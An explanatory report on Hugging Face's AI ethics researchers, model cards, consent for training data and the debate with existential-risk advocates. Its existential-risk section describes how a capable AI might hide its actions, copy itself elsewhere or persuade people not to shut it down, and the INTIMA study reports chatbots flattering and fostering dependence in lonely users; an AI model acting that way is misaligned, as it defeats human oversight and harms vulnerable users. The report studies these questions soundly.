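# Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's AI ethics work and the existential-risk view of AI safety

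## Hugging Face, its ethics researchers and the existential-risk view

Hugging Face runs the largest public website for sharing AI models and datasets. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, founded the company in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. It also employs researchers who study the ethics of AI, including Margaret Mitchell and Yacine Jernite. Most of their work concerns harms that people can observe and measure today, such as biased outputs, the use of personal data without permission, sexual deepfakes and the energy that models consume. Much of the AI safety field is concerned instead that systems far more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. The two groups disagree about which problem should get attention, money and legislation first. Hugging Face also has a commercial stake in this disagreement, because it depends on people publishing models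 freely, and some of those who fear extinction want companies not to release the most powerful models.

### The Hub and what a host answers for

Anyone can publish a model, a dataset or a "Space", an application that visitors run in their browser, on the company's website, the Hub. A model is mainly a file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine, alter it and pass it on. A model that allows this is called an open-weight model.

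The most recent figures come from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) reported that the Hub had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies used it. He did not say how many of those models people run. Still, the growth is steep for a firm that had 60 employees in 2021.

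A laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic decides which data to train each of its models on, which tests to run, whether to release the result and whose access to cut off afterwards. A host such as Hugging Face makes almost none of these decisions. The uploader has already chosen the training data and may never have recorded what it was. By the time a complaint arrives, other people may have copies of the model that deleting the page won't remove. No plausible number of staff could examine three million models one at a time before publication.

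The host also decides what information to ask of uploaders, what its rules forbid, which items rank high in its listings, who may download a restricted model, and what to take down. On a site this size, these decisions strongly affect which items the public can find and what it knows about them.

A host bears more responsibility when it serves a working tool than when it serves only a file. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter to Hugging Face about this issue. The committee cited a finding by the technology watchdog AI Forensics, previously reported by *WIRED*, that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a clothed woman in an image. Nine Spaces out of a million are too few to show how common such tools are on the Hub, but the finding does show that visitors could reach them near the top of the rankings, with no download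 or technical skill.

### The researchers

Mitchell joined Hugging Face in August 2021, after working at Google and then doing some consulting. At Google she had founded the Ethical AI group and led it with Timnit Gebru. According to Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*, Google fired both within three months, starting in December 2020, after disagreements over their paper on the dangers of large language models; Google disputes that account. Mitchell told Tech Brew that she had become good at "retrofitting ethical processes" into companies that had started without any, and now wanted a company built with ethical values from the start. Her best-known contribution is the model card, a document published with a model that describes its uses and limits. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists her as a researcher and chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face.

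Jernite took a more conventional route, completing a doctorate at New York University on language modelling and medical uses of machine learning, then spending two years at Facebook's AI research laboratory. Jernite is now head of Machine Learning and Society and, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*, leads a multidisciplinary team working on the "social and regulatory context" of AI systems. Both Jernite and Mitchell worked on data governance for BigScience, a collaboration of universities and other organisations on a large language model. Mitchell carefully distinguished the project from Hugging Face. Data handling drew her to the project, particularly the question of how anyone can consent when developers collect text from the whole web.

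Giada Pistilli is a philosopher with a doctorate from the Sorbonne. She is Hugging Face's principal ethicist and also oversees the Hub's content moderation policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Giada Pistilli*. An earlier biography, Polytechnique Insights' *Giada Pistilli*, places her on the Machine Learning and Society team, working on the ethical and legal problems of what users upload. Irene Solaiman, who had tested language models for social bias at OpenAI, became Hugging Face's head of global policy in 2022 and its chief policy officer in 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Irene Solaiman* (March 2026 version).

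Sasha Luccioni, who led Hugging Face's work on AI and climate and was the main author of its studies of energy use, has left the company. Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, reported in May 2026 that she and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce, had launched the Sustainable AI Group. Luccioni describes it as a research and advisory firm that helps enterprises measure the environmental effects of AI.

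### Who decides what

An open group of employees does part of Hugging Face's ethics work. Writing on their behalf in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022), Mitchell described people from across the company who "come together as equals" to think about machine learning in society. She thought it critical that they were "not a dedicated team", because she believed a company can make value-informed decisions throughout its work only if everyone involved shares the responsibility. The group declined to issue a list of principles for the whole company and promised to publish its reasoning for each project.

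By September 2022 the visible results were mostly tools and rules for users. Hugging Face had opened a channel for public comment on any model, dataset or Space, and had written a code of conduct and content guidelines. It also had software to find skews in data and track the carbon emissions of training. In the week of the newsletter it added a button for flagging a model or Space over an ethical or legal problem. The group takes a broad view of ethics. Its public page sorts ethical work into six categories, one of which starts with the question of whether a system works. That category's examples include test results broken down by group and demonstrations of models failing for people of a certain gender, age or skin type.

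The newsletter contains no rule that would let the circle stop a launch, overrule a manager or remove a model. This is a weakness in the design, because when responsibility belongs to everyone, a manager who ignores the advice has broken no procedure. Mitchell's career is a partial argument for the informal approach. She had a dedicated team at Google, and it lost both its leaders within three months. An informal circle has no head for a company to dismiss, and some of its members may be the engineers who build the product.

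The other arrangement is Jernite's team, whose job is research and policy. Hugging Face's *Giada Pistilli* lists an article she published on the Hub in late 2025, "3+ Years of ML & Society at Hugging Face", so the team probably dates from 2022 or shortly before. Solaiman's profile, Hugging Face's *Irene Solaiman*, lists an ML & Society Team and a Policy Team separately. The published descriptions of Jernite's team cover research, data documentation and regulation, and mention no veto over products or commercial deals.

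Pistilli's oversight of the content moderation policy is the closest to a binding power in any of these job descriptions, because rules about what may stay on the Hub constrain uploaders in a way that advice does not. But those rules also have to be enforced across millions of pages, and even with a named overseer, the policy did not keep the seven undressing tools from ranking highly.

### How Delangue presents the work

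Hugging Face publicly describes its position as "responsible openness". On its policy page, it claims to invest heavily in "ethics-forward research", transparency and safeguards, and lists its submissions to governments. Delangue, the chief executive, testified to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in June 2023 and gave a statement to the opening session of the Senate's AI Insight Forum in September. Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist, gave the forum her own statement in November. The company presents both executives' and scientists' input to Congress as its contribution to policy.

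Delangue gave his version in a TIME interview that same year. Asked whether wide distribution of advanced AI was dangerous, he answered that leaving power and understanding with a few was the greater danger. He presented the ethics work as a safeguard. He said that Hugging Face could enforce community standards that stop harmful models from spreading, that it let developers share a model only with a chosen group, for example for research, and that it had "value-informed processes within the organization", a phrase very close to Mitchell's wording of the year before.

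Mitchell had called the company an experiment and asked what a technology firm with ethics in mind from the start would look like, while Delangue cited its processes in his interview as a reason to trust openness. Mitchell told Tech Brew that she loves building models and does not want to stop technology, but that she has "interest in slowing technology" so that people develop it more deliberately, and in regulating it. Delangue also favoured regulation, which he thought openness makes possible because regulators cannot govern what they cannot see into, but he did not ask for anyone to slow down. The July 2026 letter is evidence against the claim, in its strong form, that community standards keep harmful models from spreading.

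### The existential-risk view

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In this report, the existential-risk view is that AI safety work and policy should give priority to preventing extinction or an irreversible loss of control over AI. Others would give priority to present-day harms from systems already in use. The two sides disagree about priorities, and someone on either side can accept that the other's problem is real.

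In *Machine Learning Experts*, a Hugging Face interview series, Britney Muller asked Mitchell whether people should fear AI taking over the world. Mitchell would not rule out very bad outcomes. She recalled a system at Microsoft that turned images into language. When she gave it photographs of a huge explosion at a place where many people worked, it described the view as beautiful. People photograph sunsets and fireworks far more often than disasters, so the model had learned that colour in the sky is good. She said that if such a model had access to actions, it would be one hop away from blowing up buildings. She wanted people to think about the worst cases and try to prevent them, but she thought "the biggest thing right now" was that AI could widen the divide between those who have power and those who do not.

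The catastrophe she describes starts from lopsided data, which somebody could have found by examining the training set. The existential-risk argument instead starts from the capability of the systems AI companies are trying to build, which would outperform people at planning, persuasion, programming and research, including research on AI itself. Training rewards a system for behaving well in the situations its developers thought to include, but it does not let them specify the system's aims directly or determine them afterwards with any confidence. A system might therefore pass every test and still pursue something nobody intended.

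With a weak system this is a nuisance, and the developers switch it off and retrain it. A system that plans better than its overseers is harder to correct. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody shuts the system down or changes the aim, so a capable system would have a reason to hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere, or persuade people to leave it running. The argument applies even if the system is neither malicious nor conscious, as long as it is competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

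The argument for prioritizing existential risk also depends on whether people can recover from a failure and learn from it. Societies mostly learn safety from accidents. When a bridge falls, engineers change the rules for the next one. A company can withdraw a biased hiring system and compensate at least some of the people it rejected, though in practice many get nothing. After extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could apply the lesson. Precautions therefore have to be in place before the first failure, and on this reasoning even a fairly small probability of such a failure would justify a large effort.

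In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, stated the conclusion in one sentence: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no probability, date or remedy, which must have made it easier to sign. Delangue appeared before the House committee the following month.

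The warnings of September 2026 were much more specific. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people developing the technology sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the post passed 150 million views. Delangue was among those who replied. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, confirmed that the staff do believe this. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

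*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A senior Pentagon official dismissed all of this as a doom loop.

These statements are good evidence of what people inside the laboratories think. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, so his warning is hard to explain as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, and Hubinger still worked there when he made his statement. The statements are weaker evidence of how large the danger is. There are no past cases on which to base an estimate, so Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgement by someone with an unusually close view of the systems.

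## Documentation and consent on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's ethics researchers have focused much of their work on getting developers to document what a model is for, how they tested it and what data went into it. They have also tried to work out whose permission a developer needs before training on other people's text, code or pictures.

### The parts of a model card

Mitchell proposed the model card while she was still at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested that anyone who releases a trained model should publish one or two pages with it, in nine parts. "Model details" gives the developer, date, version, licence and a contact address. "Intended use" covers the tasks the developer designed the model for and those it is unfit for. "Factors" lists whatever might change the model's performance, such as the skin type of the person in a photograph,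 the camera or the lighting. "Metrics" explains which errors the developer counted and why. The other five parts cover the test data, the training data, the test results, ethical considerations and caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues cared most about the results, which they wanted developers to break down by group and by combinations of groups. They explained why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company had hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in factory jobs. An average error rate can hide the same kind of gap. One of their two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. These errors would be tolerable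 in an app that picks out cheerful holiday pictures, but a developer with users of all ages would want to retrain the model before using it.

The format's inventors acknowledged weaknesses in it. They let developers withhold details of proprietary training data. They also wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommended outside audits. They meant a card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the likely benefits outweighed the risks. The Hub requires no such review before publication, so a card there may describe a model that nobody but its maker has examined.

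### BLOOM's card

In 2022 the BigScience collaboration trained BLOOM, a text-generating model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. Mitchell, Pistilli and Jernite are listed first among the writers of its model card, so the card is a fair test of how well the format works when experts use it.

BigScience's model card for *bloom* puts biomedical, legal, political and financial uses out of scope, along with scoring people for jobs, education or credit, so a hospital or bank can quickly decide whether to use the model. The card also shows that Yoruba makes up 0.006 percent of the training data, from which a publisher in Nigeria can conclude that it should run its own tests.

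It is much harder to learn how well BLOOM works. BigScience names language, subject area and demographic characteristics as factors likely to change the model's behaviour, but reports no results for any of them. According to a warning in red, the section used to contain many more results, but they were incorrect and BigScience had released them without its evaluation group's approval. The remaining results come mainly from a programming test, in which BLOOM solved about 16 percent of the problems on its first attempt. BigScience lists the figures for carbon emissions and electricity use as "forthcoming".

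BigScience deserves credit for the warning, since many developers would have quietly deleted the bad numbers. But the card lists risks such as stereotypes, hateful language and personal information without giving their frequencies, so a reader can't tell whether BLOOM might print somebody's personal details once in a hundred answers or once in a million.

### How much of the Hub has documentation

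*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of model cards, describes the Hub as it was on 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models there, 32,111, or 43 percent, had cards. Those models drew 90.5 percent of downloads, so most of the models without cards had few users.

Liang and colleagues used keyword-search software and found a section on training in 74.3 percent of the cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4 percent, on evaluation in 15.4 percent and on environmental impact in 2 percent. Automatic model-building tools had apparently written about 85 percent of the environmental sections. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent had cards that covered limitations and 47 percent had cards that covered evaluation. A keyword search shows only that a developer wrote something on a subject, so these rates, if anything, overstate how well the cards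 covered it.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether documentation affects use. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as controls. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5). In the batch with the other 26 models, they rose by 2.2 percent, no more than among the controls.

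The team suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday had masked the effect in the larger batch. But they uploaded the batches only a week apart, and the three weeks after each upload included Thanksgiving, so the holiday poorly explains the difference. The experiment leaves the effect on downloads uncertain. Downloads are also an odd measure of success, because a candid card ought to deter some people.

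*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hub cards and found that over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs, but only about 20 percent addressed interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the Hub, whereas this sample is tiny, so the two studies don't show that coverage of evaluation has risen from 15 percent to 90 percent since 2022.

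Documentation of training data has clearly got worse. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), including Jernite and Solaiman, had access to Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Paid annotators recorded what the developers of 2,875 heavily downloaded models had disclosed. The table gives each kind of model's share of downloads.

| Period | Training data disclosed and available | Training data not disclosed |
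|---|---|---|
| 2022 and earlier | 79.3% | 9.8% |
| 2023 | 58.5% | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| 2025, to August | 39.8% | 43.1% |

These are shares of downloads, so a few very popular models can change them a lot. Until 2022 people mostly downloaded small models for classifying and searching text, whose developers usually disclosed their training data. People now mostly download much larger generative models, whose developers have more commercial reason to keep their data secret. A downloaded model is half as likely as before to have disclosed training data, though the typical hobbyist may be no more secretive.

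The 2,875 models account for about half of all downloads over those five years. At 40 minutes a card, one person could document all of them in roughly a working year, and Hugging Face already writes cards for its most downloaded models. A bigger obstacle than labour is that outsiders can't document training data that a developer won't disclose.

### Consent, and who can give it

An opt-in rule lets a developer use somebody's data only after that person agrees, while an opt-out rule lets the developer use it until the person objects. A licence is a standing permission that an author attaches to a work, on stated conditions, without knowing who will use it. Open-source programmers routinely license their code this way, but most people who write on the web attach no licence to their writing, and making it public doesn't create one.

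The most thorough scheme from Hugging Face's researchers came out of BigScience. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022) divided the work among six roles. If a radio station has an archive of transcripts, for example, the station and the people who spoke on air are the rights-holders. The station, or a library acting with its agreement, is the data provider and hands over the transcripts on conditions such as research use only. A data host stores them, preferably in a place with similar laws and customs. Data modelers ask the host for access to the transcripts and train models on them. A stewardship organisation brings these parties together and supplies standard licences. Helpers, such as lawyers and advocacy groups, check its decisions against the law and the interests of the people affected.

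Each party passes on the conditions it received, along with any of its own. Suppose a guest on an old programme objects to finding her medical history in the transcripts. The host has to delete the passage. The modelers have promised not to share their copies, and may also have to download a new version after a fixed period, so that their copies no longer contain the passage either.

All this depends on the host controlling the copies, so Jernite and colleagues wanted hosts to share data under access restrictions or binding agreements rather than as free downloads. They judged consent "difficult if not practically impossible" on public dataset repositories such as Hugging Face's, because uploaders decide for themselves whether they may share the data and often lack the expertise to know. Jernite, Mitchell and Luccioni were ethics researchers at Hugging Face when they signed the paper, so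 they were describing a limitation of their own employer's main product.

According to *BLOOM* (2022), BigScience could distribute only 223 of the 498 components of its training data because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians. It offered demonstrations for exploring the rest. Respecting the custodians' wishes made the model harder for outsiders to inspect, and a developer who values both consent and full disclosure will keep facing this conflict.

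### A removal request to The Stack

The Stack is a large collection of source code for training models. BigCode, a collaboration that Hugging Face leads with the software company ServiceNow, first released it in October 2022. In the accompanying paper, *The Stack* (2022), the team said it wanted programmers to decide whether models could learn from their code. The code came from GitHub, the main public website for sharing software. BigCode took code only if its licence allowed free reuse, and then let owners withdraw it.

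Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) conceded in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* that licences alone were not enough, since many programmers had chosen theirs before code-writing models existed. They also wrote that they kept only code whose licence had no attribution clause. This seems inconsistent with terms of use that tell downloaders to honour attribution clauses where required.

In June 2023, programmers could enter their GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of their repositories (the folders in which programmers keep a project) were in The Stack, and follow a link to request their removal. This took two clicks for anyone who was logged in. BigCode checked that the account making the request owned the code, then left the repositories out of the next version. According to its *Datasets*, BigCode also stored the request so that the code stayed out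 of later versions, and required everyone who downloaded The Stack to move to the newest one.

She is a month too late for StarCoder, which BigCode released on 4 May. Hughes and colleagues describe removing specific information from trained weights as an open technical challenge, so StarCoder keeps whatever it learned from her code. People had also downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by then, and their duty to update their copies is only a promise. If another programmer has copied her code into a different repository, as her licence allows, that copy stays in the dataset. *StarCoder* (2023) lists this among the limitations of the opt-out, which covers repositories and not the code itself.

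Her request does take effect for the next model. Before training StarCoder2, the team announced its plans and accepted requests until 20 November 2023.

Few people have used the procedure, according to published figures. For the first round, *SantaCoder* (2023) reports nine requests covering 299 repositories, of which 138 were in the dataset. Forty-four people had opted out by the time BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder. For StarCoder2, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the team removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, or 22,066 files from a collection of about 654 million.

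Programmers may not mind their code being used, but those who have never heard of The Stack can't object to it. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 50 people, most of whom felt neutral or positive about the use of their code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But they found their participants through open-data events and a research community, so these people already knew about the dataset and had a friendly explanation of it. Of those who did opt out, some wanted an opt-in rule or payment, some feared legal liability if a model reproduced their work, and some thought their code was too poor to learn from.

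The protection has since weakened in one important respect. In 2026, Hugging Face's code team released a third version, built from a crawl of GitHub completed in August 2025. The full corpus of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* covers 224 million repositories and includes files for which the software detected no licence. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* points out that such files give the public no right to reuse them. Opting out is the only form of consent left to the people who wrote them, and they can do so only after their code has been collected. The full corpus also contains unredacted emails, passwords and access keys that people had left in public code. Hugging Face masks these in a smaller version meant for training, but warns that it will miss some.

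Hugging Face removes opted-out repositories before each patch release of that training set, but older releases may remain available. In *Legal issue(s)*, a programmer who posts as arborelia complained that their code had been removed from release 2.1 of the second version while Hugging Face was still distributing release 2.0.1, which was used to train StarCoder2. If the complaint is accurate, the company was requiring downloaders to update while still distributing the old data.

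Opting out can be harder for contributors to shared projects. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion on the forum of the NixOS software project, a contributor objected to having their work included but could not withdraw it, because the repositories belong to the organisation. Another participant asked why anyone would contribute under the MIT licence, which permits use "without restriction", and then object to a use. The contributor answered that they were happy for others to benefit from the code but had not agreed to training. They also said that the licence requires a copyright notice, which model developers drop. A third participant wanted the code included so that models would get better at Nix.

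The licence argument covers only what the law may allow. BigCode had also promised to let programmers decide whether their code was used, but for shared projects, whoever controls the account decides.

### Posts, likenesses and moderation

Consent is easier to handle for code than for social media posts, because programmers are used to licences and the owner of a repository is usually easy to identify. In November 2024 a Hugging Face employee published a dataset of one million posts from the social network Bluesky, and withdrew it after users objected. The posts were public, but few of the people who wrote them could have expected to find them in a training set, and no open-source licence covered them. An opt-out would have helped only those who thought to look. Withdrawing the dataset was the right response, though it could not remove copies that others had already made.

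Models that imitate real people in sexual images are harder still. Someone can train a small add-on for an open image generator, called an adapter, on photographs of one person, and anyone who downloads it can then make new pictures of that person. The technique is ordinary. Longpre and colleagues describe thousands of hobbyists making adapters, many of them for artistic styles, after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022. A licence to use the photographs would not mean that the subject had agreed to appear in pornography. Only requiring the subject's permission in advance would protect them, because the harm begins when the first image circulates, often before they know the model exists and can opt out.

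Hugging Face described its moderation tools in its 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, on "ethical openness". If users flag content as high risk, the company considers lowering its visibility in the rankings, asking the owner to restrict access or make it private, or disabling access. It prefers to judge case by case and expects owners to make reasonable efforts to answer reports.

This procedure suits a dispute over a biased dataset, where a public discussion may teach both sides something, but it suits the victim of a sexual deepfake badly. Flagging opens a conversation on the item's community page, so she would have to draw attention to the model and might end up arguing with the person who made it. The "Not For All Audiences" tag doesn't protect her either, because it only shows visitors a warning before sexual or violent material, which they can dismiss with a click.

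Restricted access, or gating, varies a good deal in strictness. According to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, users must accept the terms and share a username and email address to download the dataset. BigCode has stricter requirements for its collection of personal information found in code, and its maintainers approve researchers case by case. Case-by-case approval could keep dangerous material from casual users, but someone has to review every application. Gated models of any kind made up under 4 percent of downloads in 2025.

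The outside evidence on sexual images is narrow but discouraging. The AI Forensics finding about highly ranked undressing tools does not estimate how many adapters of particular people the Hub holds. But it suggests that Hugging Face was not making good use of the mildest measure on its own list, lowering a tool's ranking. The company's moderators could repeat the test with a single picture, and would need to test only the Spaces near the top of the rankings.

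## The argument for putting present-day harms first

The ethics researchers give three reasons for putting present-day harms first, and these differ a good deal in strength. They argue that people can measure present-day harms but can only guess at the chance of human extinction. For example, a moderator can test an undressing tool with a single picture, but nobody can run a comparable test for extinction. They add that attention and money are limited, so talk of extinction takes some of both away from people whom AI is already hurting. Finally, they think that describing AI as an independent actor takes responsibility off the companies that build it.

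### The reply to the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper that Mitchell and Gebru had clashed with Google over. The title compares language models to parrots, which repeat words without understanding them.

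Mitchell, Gebru and their co-authors Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes much of it. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and wanted people to look instead at AI companies' exploitative practices, which were concentrating power and increasing inequality. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

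The institute answered that it was not ignoring present-day harms. It acknowledged discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage, and thanked the scholars who document them. Both sides accepted that these harms were real but disagreed over whether the letter made them harder to address.

### Measuring present-day harms

In a 2023 TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, Luccioni argued that nobody knew what would happen in 10 or 20 years, but that researchers could measure what AI was doing now. She had found that training BLOOM used as much energy as 30 homes do in a year and emitted 25 tons of carbon dioxide. In later work, she found that replacing a small, efficient model with a large language model produced 14 times more carbon for the same task. She also helped create CodeCarbon, software that estimates the energy use and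 emissions of training code as it runs, so that developers can choose a smaller model or a cleaner power supply.

Twenty-five tons of emissions is not much for a project with a thousand researchers. Measuring a harm can just as easily show that it is minor as that it is serious. Luccioni's stronger point was that similar models such as GPT-3 emitted about 20 times more, and that technology companies were not measuring or disclosing their emissions.

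Bias in generated images is hard to measure because the people in them are invented and have no actual gender or ethnicity. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Christopher Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite dealt with this by generating two sets of portraits with DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts for the first set specified gender and ethnicity, and those for the second specified a profession. They then compared how the two sets varied. All three systems under-represented marginalised groups, though to different extents.

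Such measurements can show developers which problems have eased and which have not. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight image models and found that all except the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, produced a fairly even balance of men and women. They did much worse on racial diversity. None of the eight is newer than 2024, so the results may not hold for current systems.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) measured whether chatbots encourage people to treat them as companions in *INTIMA*. They collected 698 posts containing the word "companion" from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and selected 53 detailed personal accounts. From these they listed behaviours such as naming the chatbot, preferring it to people or using it in place of therapy. They then had three open-weight models write messages that users might send in each situation, 368 in total. In one, a grateful user tells the chatbot that it seems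 to be the only one who truly understands them.

The team sent each message once to four models: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model, Qwen-3, rated each reply low, medium or high on a list of traits. Some traits reinforce companionship, such as excessive agreement, humanlike talk about feelings and attempts to prolong the conversation. Others maintain boundaries, such as referring the user to friends or a professional, or pointing out that the chatbot is a program.

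All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude was the most likely to refuse a human role when users spoke of love or friendship. But when users disclosed loneliness, grief or a hard time, Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues concluded that boundaries weaken when users are more vulnerable, a conclusion that fits Claude much better than o3-mini.

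One reply per message and one AI judge are a weak basis for comparing companies. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the same ratings with a panel of three judges, who all gave different answers in only about 1.6 percent of cases. Random choices would have produced three different answers 22 percent of the time, so the categories seem reasonably clear, although two-to-one splits may have been far more common.

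No users took part in the INTIMA tests, so the results show what models write, but not whether anyone became lonelier or more dependent. Kaffee and colleagues infer the danger from psychological theories of attachment. Safety researchers also rely on theory to link present behaviour to harm when they stage situations in which a model could deceive its overseers and count how often it does. The existential-risk view therefore has some measurements to support it, though it requires a longer chain of inference from them to the harm.

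### Forecasts of extinction

Mitchell's more basic objection to the forecasts is that nobody has defined what they predict. Many concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities. Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, also of Hugging Face, helped write *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the shared term gives an "illusion of consensus" among people who want quite different things. The paper also warns that nobody can refute a claim about a goal this vague. Speaking to the Financial Times about the paper, Mitchell dismissed AGI as "vibes and snake oil", a remark repeated in Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*.

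This is a good objection to a forecast that AGI will arrive in a particular year. It is weaker against the argument about losing control, which depends only on AI having certain abilities, such as recognising a test or copying itself to another computer. Researchers can define these abilities and test for them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask the field to state specific goals, and people who fear extinction could likewise specify the abilities that worry them.

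Part of the 2023 reply is also out of date. It treated "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary, but AI systems now match or beat specialists at many tasks in mathematics and programming. Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, defended the original metaphor by arguing that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so wrongly conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. She is right that fluency doesn't prove intelligence, but a system that can break into a computer network is dangerous whether or not it is intelligent.

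The more serious problem with the premise is that a risk can be large even if it is hard to measure. If nobody has inspected a dam, its owner doesn't know that it is safe. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made a similar point in defence of the pause letter, saying that it was practical to consider events that seem unlikely but would be dire. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price criticised a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about doomsday. He asked why they should not care about both kinds of risk, and thought the editorial had overlooked how people ordinarily manage catastrophic risks.

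*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the middle position taken by Britain's House of Lords. The Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but would not rule out catastrophe, partly because there were no early-warning indicators.

### Does extinction talk crowd out other concerns?

Luccioni told Motherboard in 2023 that the pause letter was "essentially misdirection", in an interview that the blog Birchtree quotes. She wanted legislators to require more openness about training data and to regulate where companies could use language models. But the letter misdirected people only if it led them to pay less attention to these matters.

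Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

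Reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. The result that best supported the critics came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in the third experiment consistently considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

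Critics of the ethics researchers have made too much of this. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". But five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage. Participants can also rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose. Gilardi himself drew a milder conclusion, published by the University of Zurich, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

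Warnings of extinction may not even capture public attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, campaigners who mainly fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present-day harms too.

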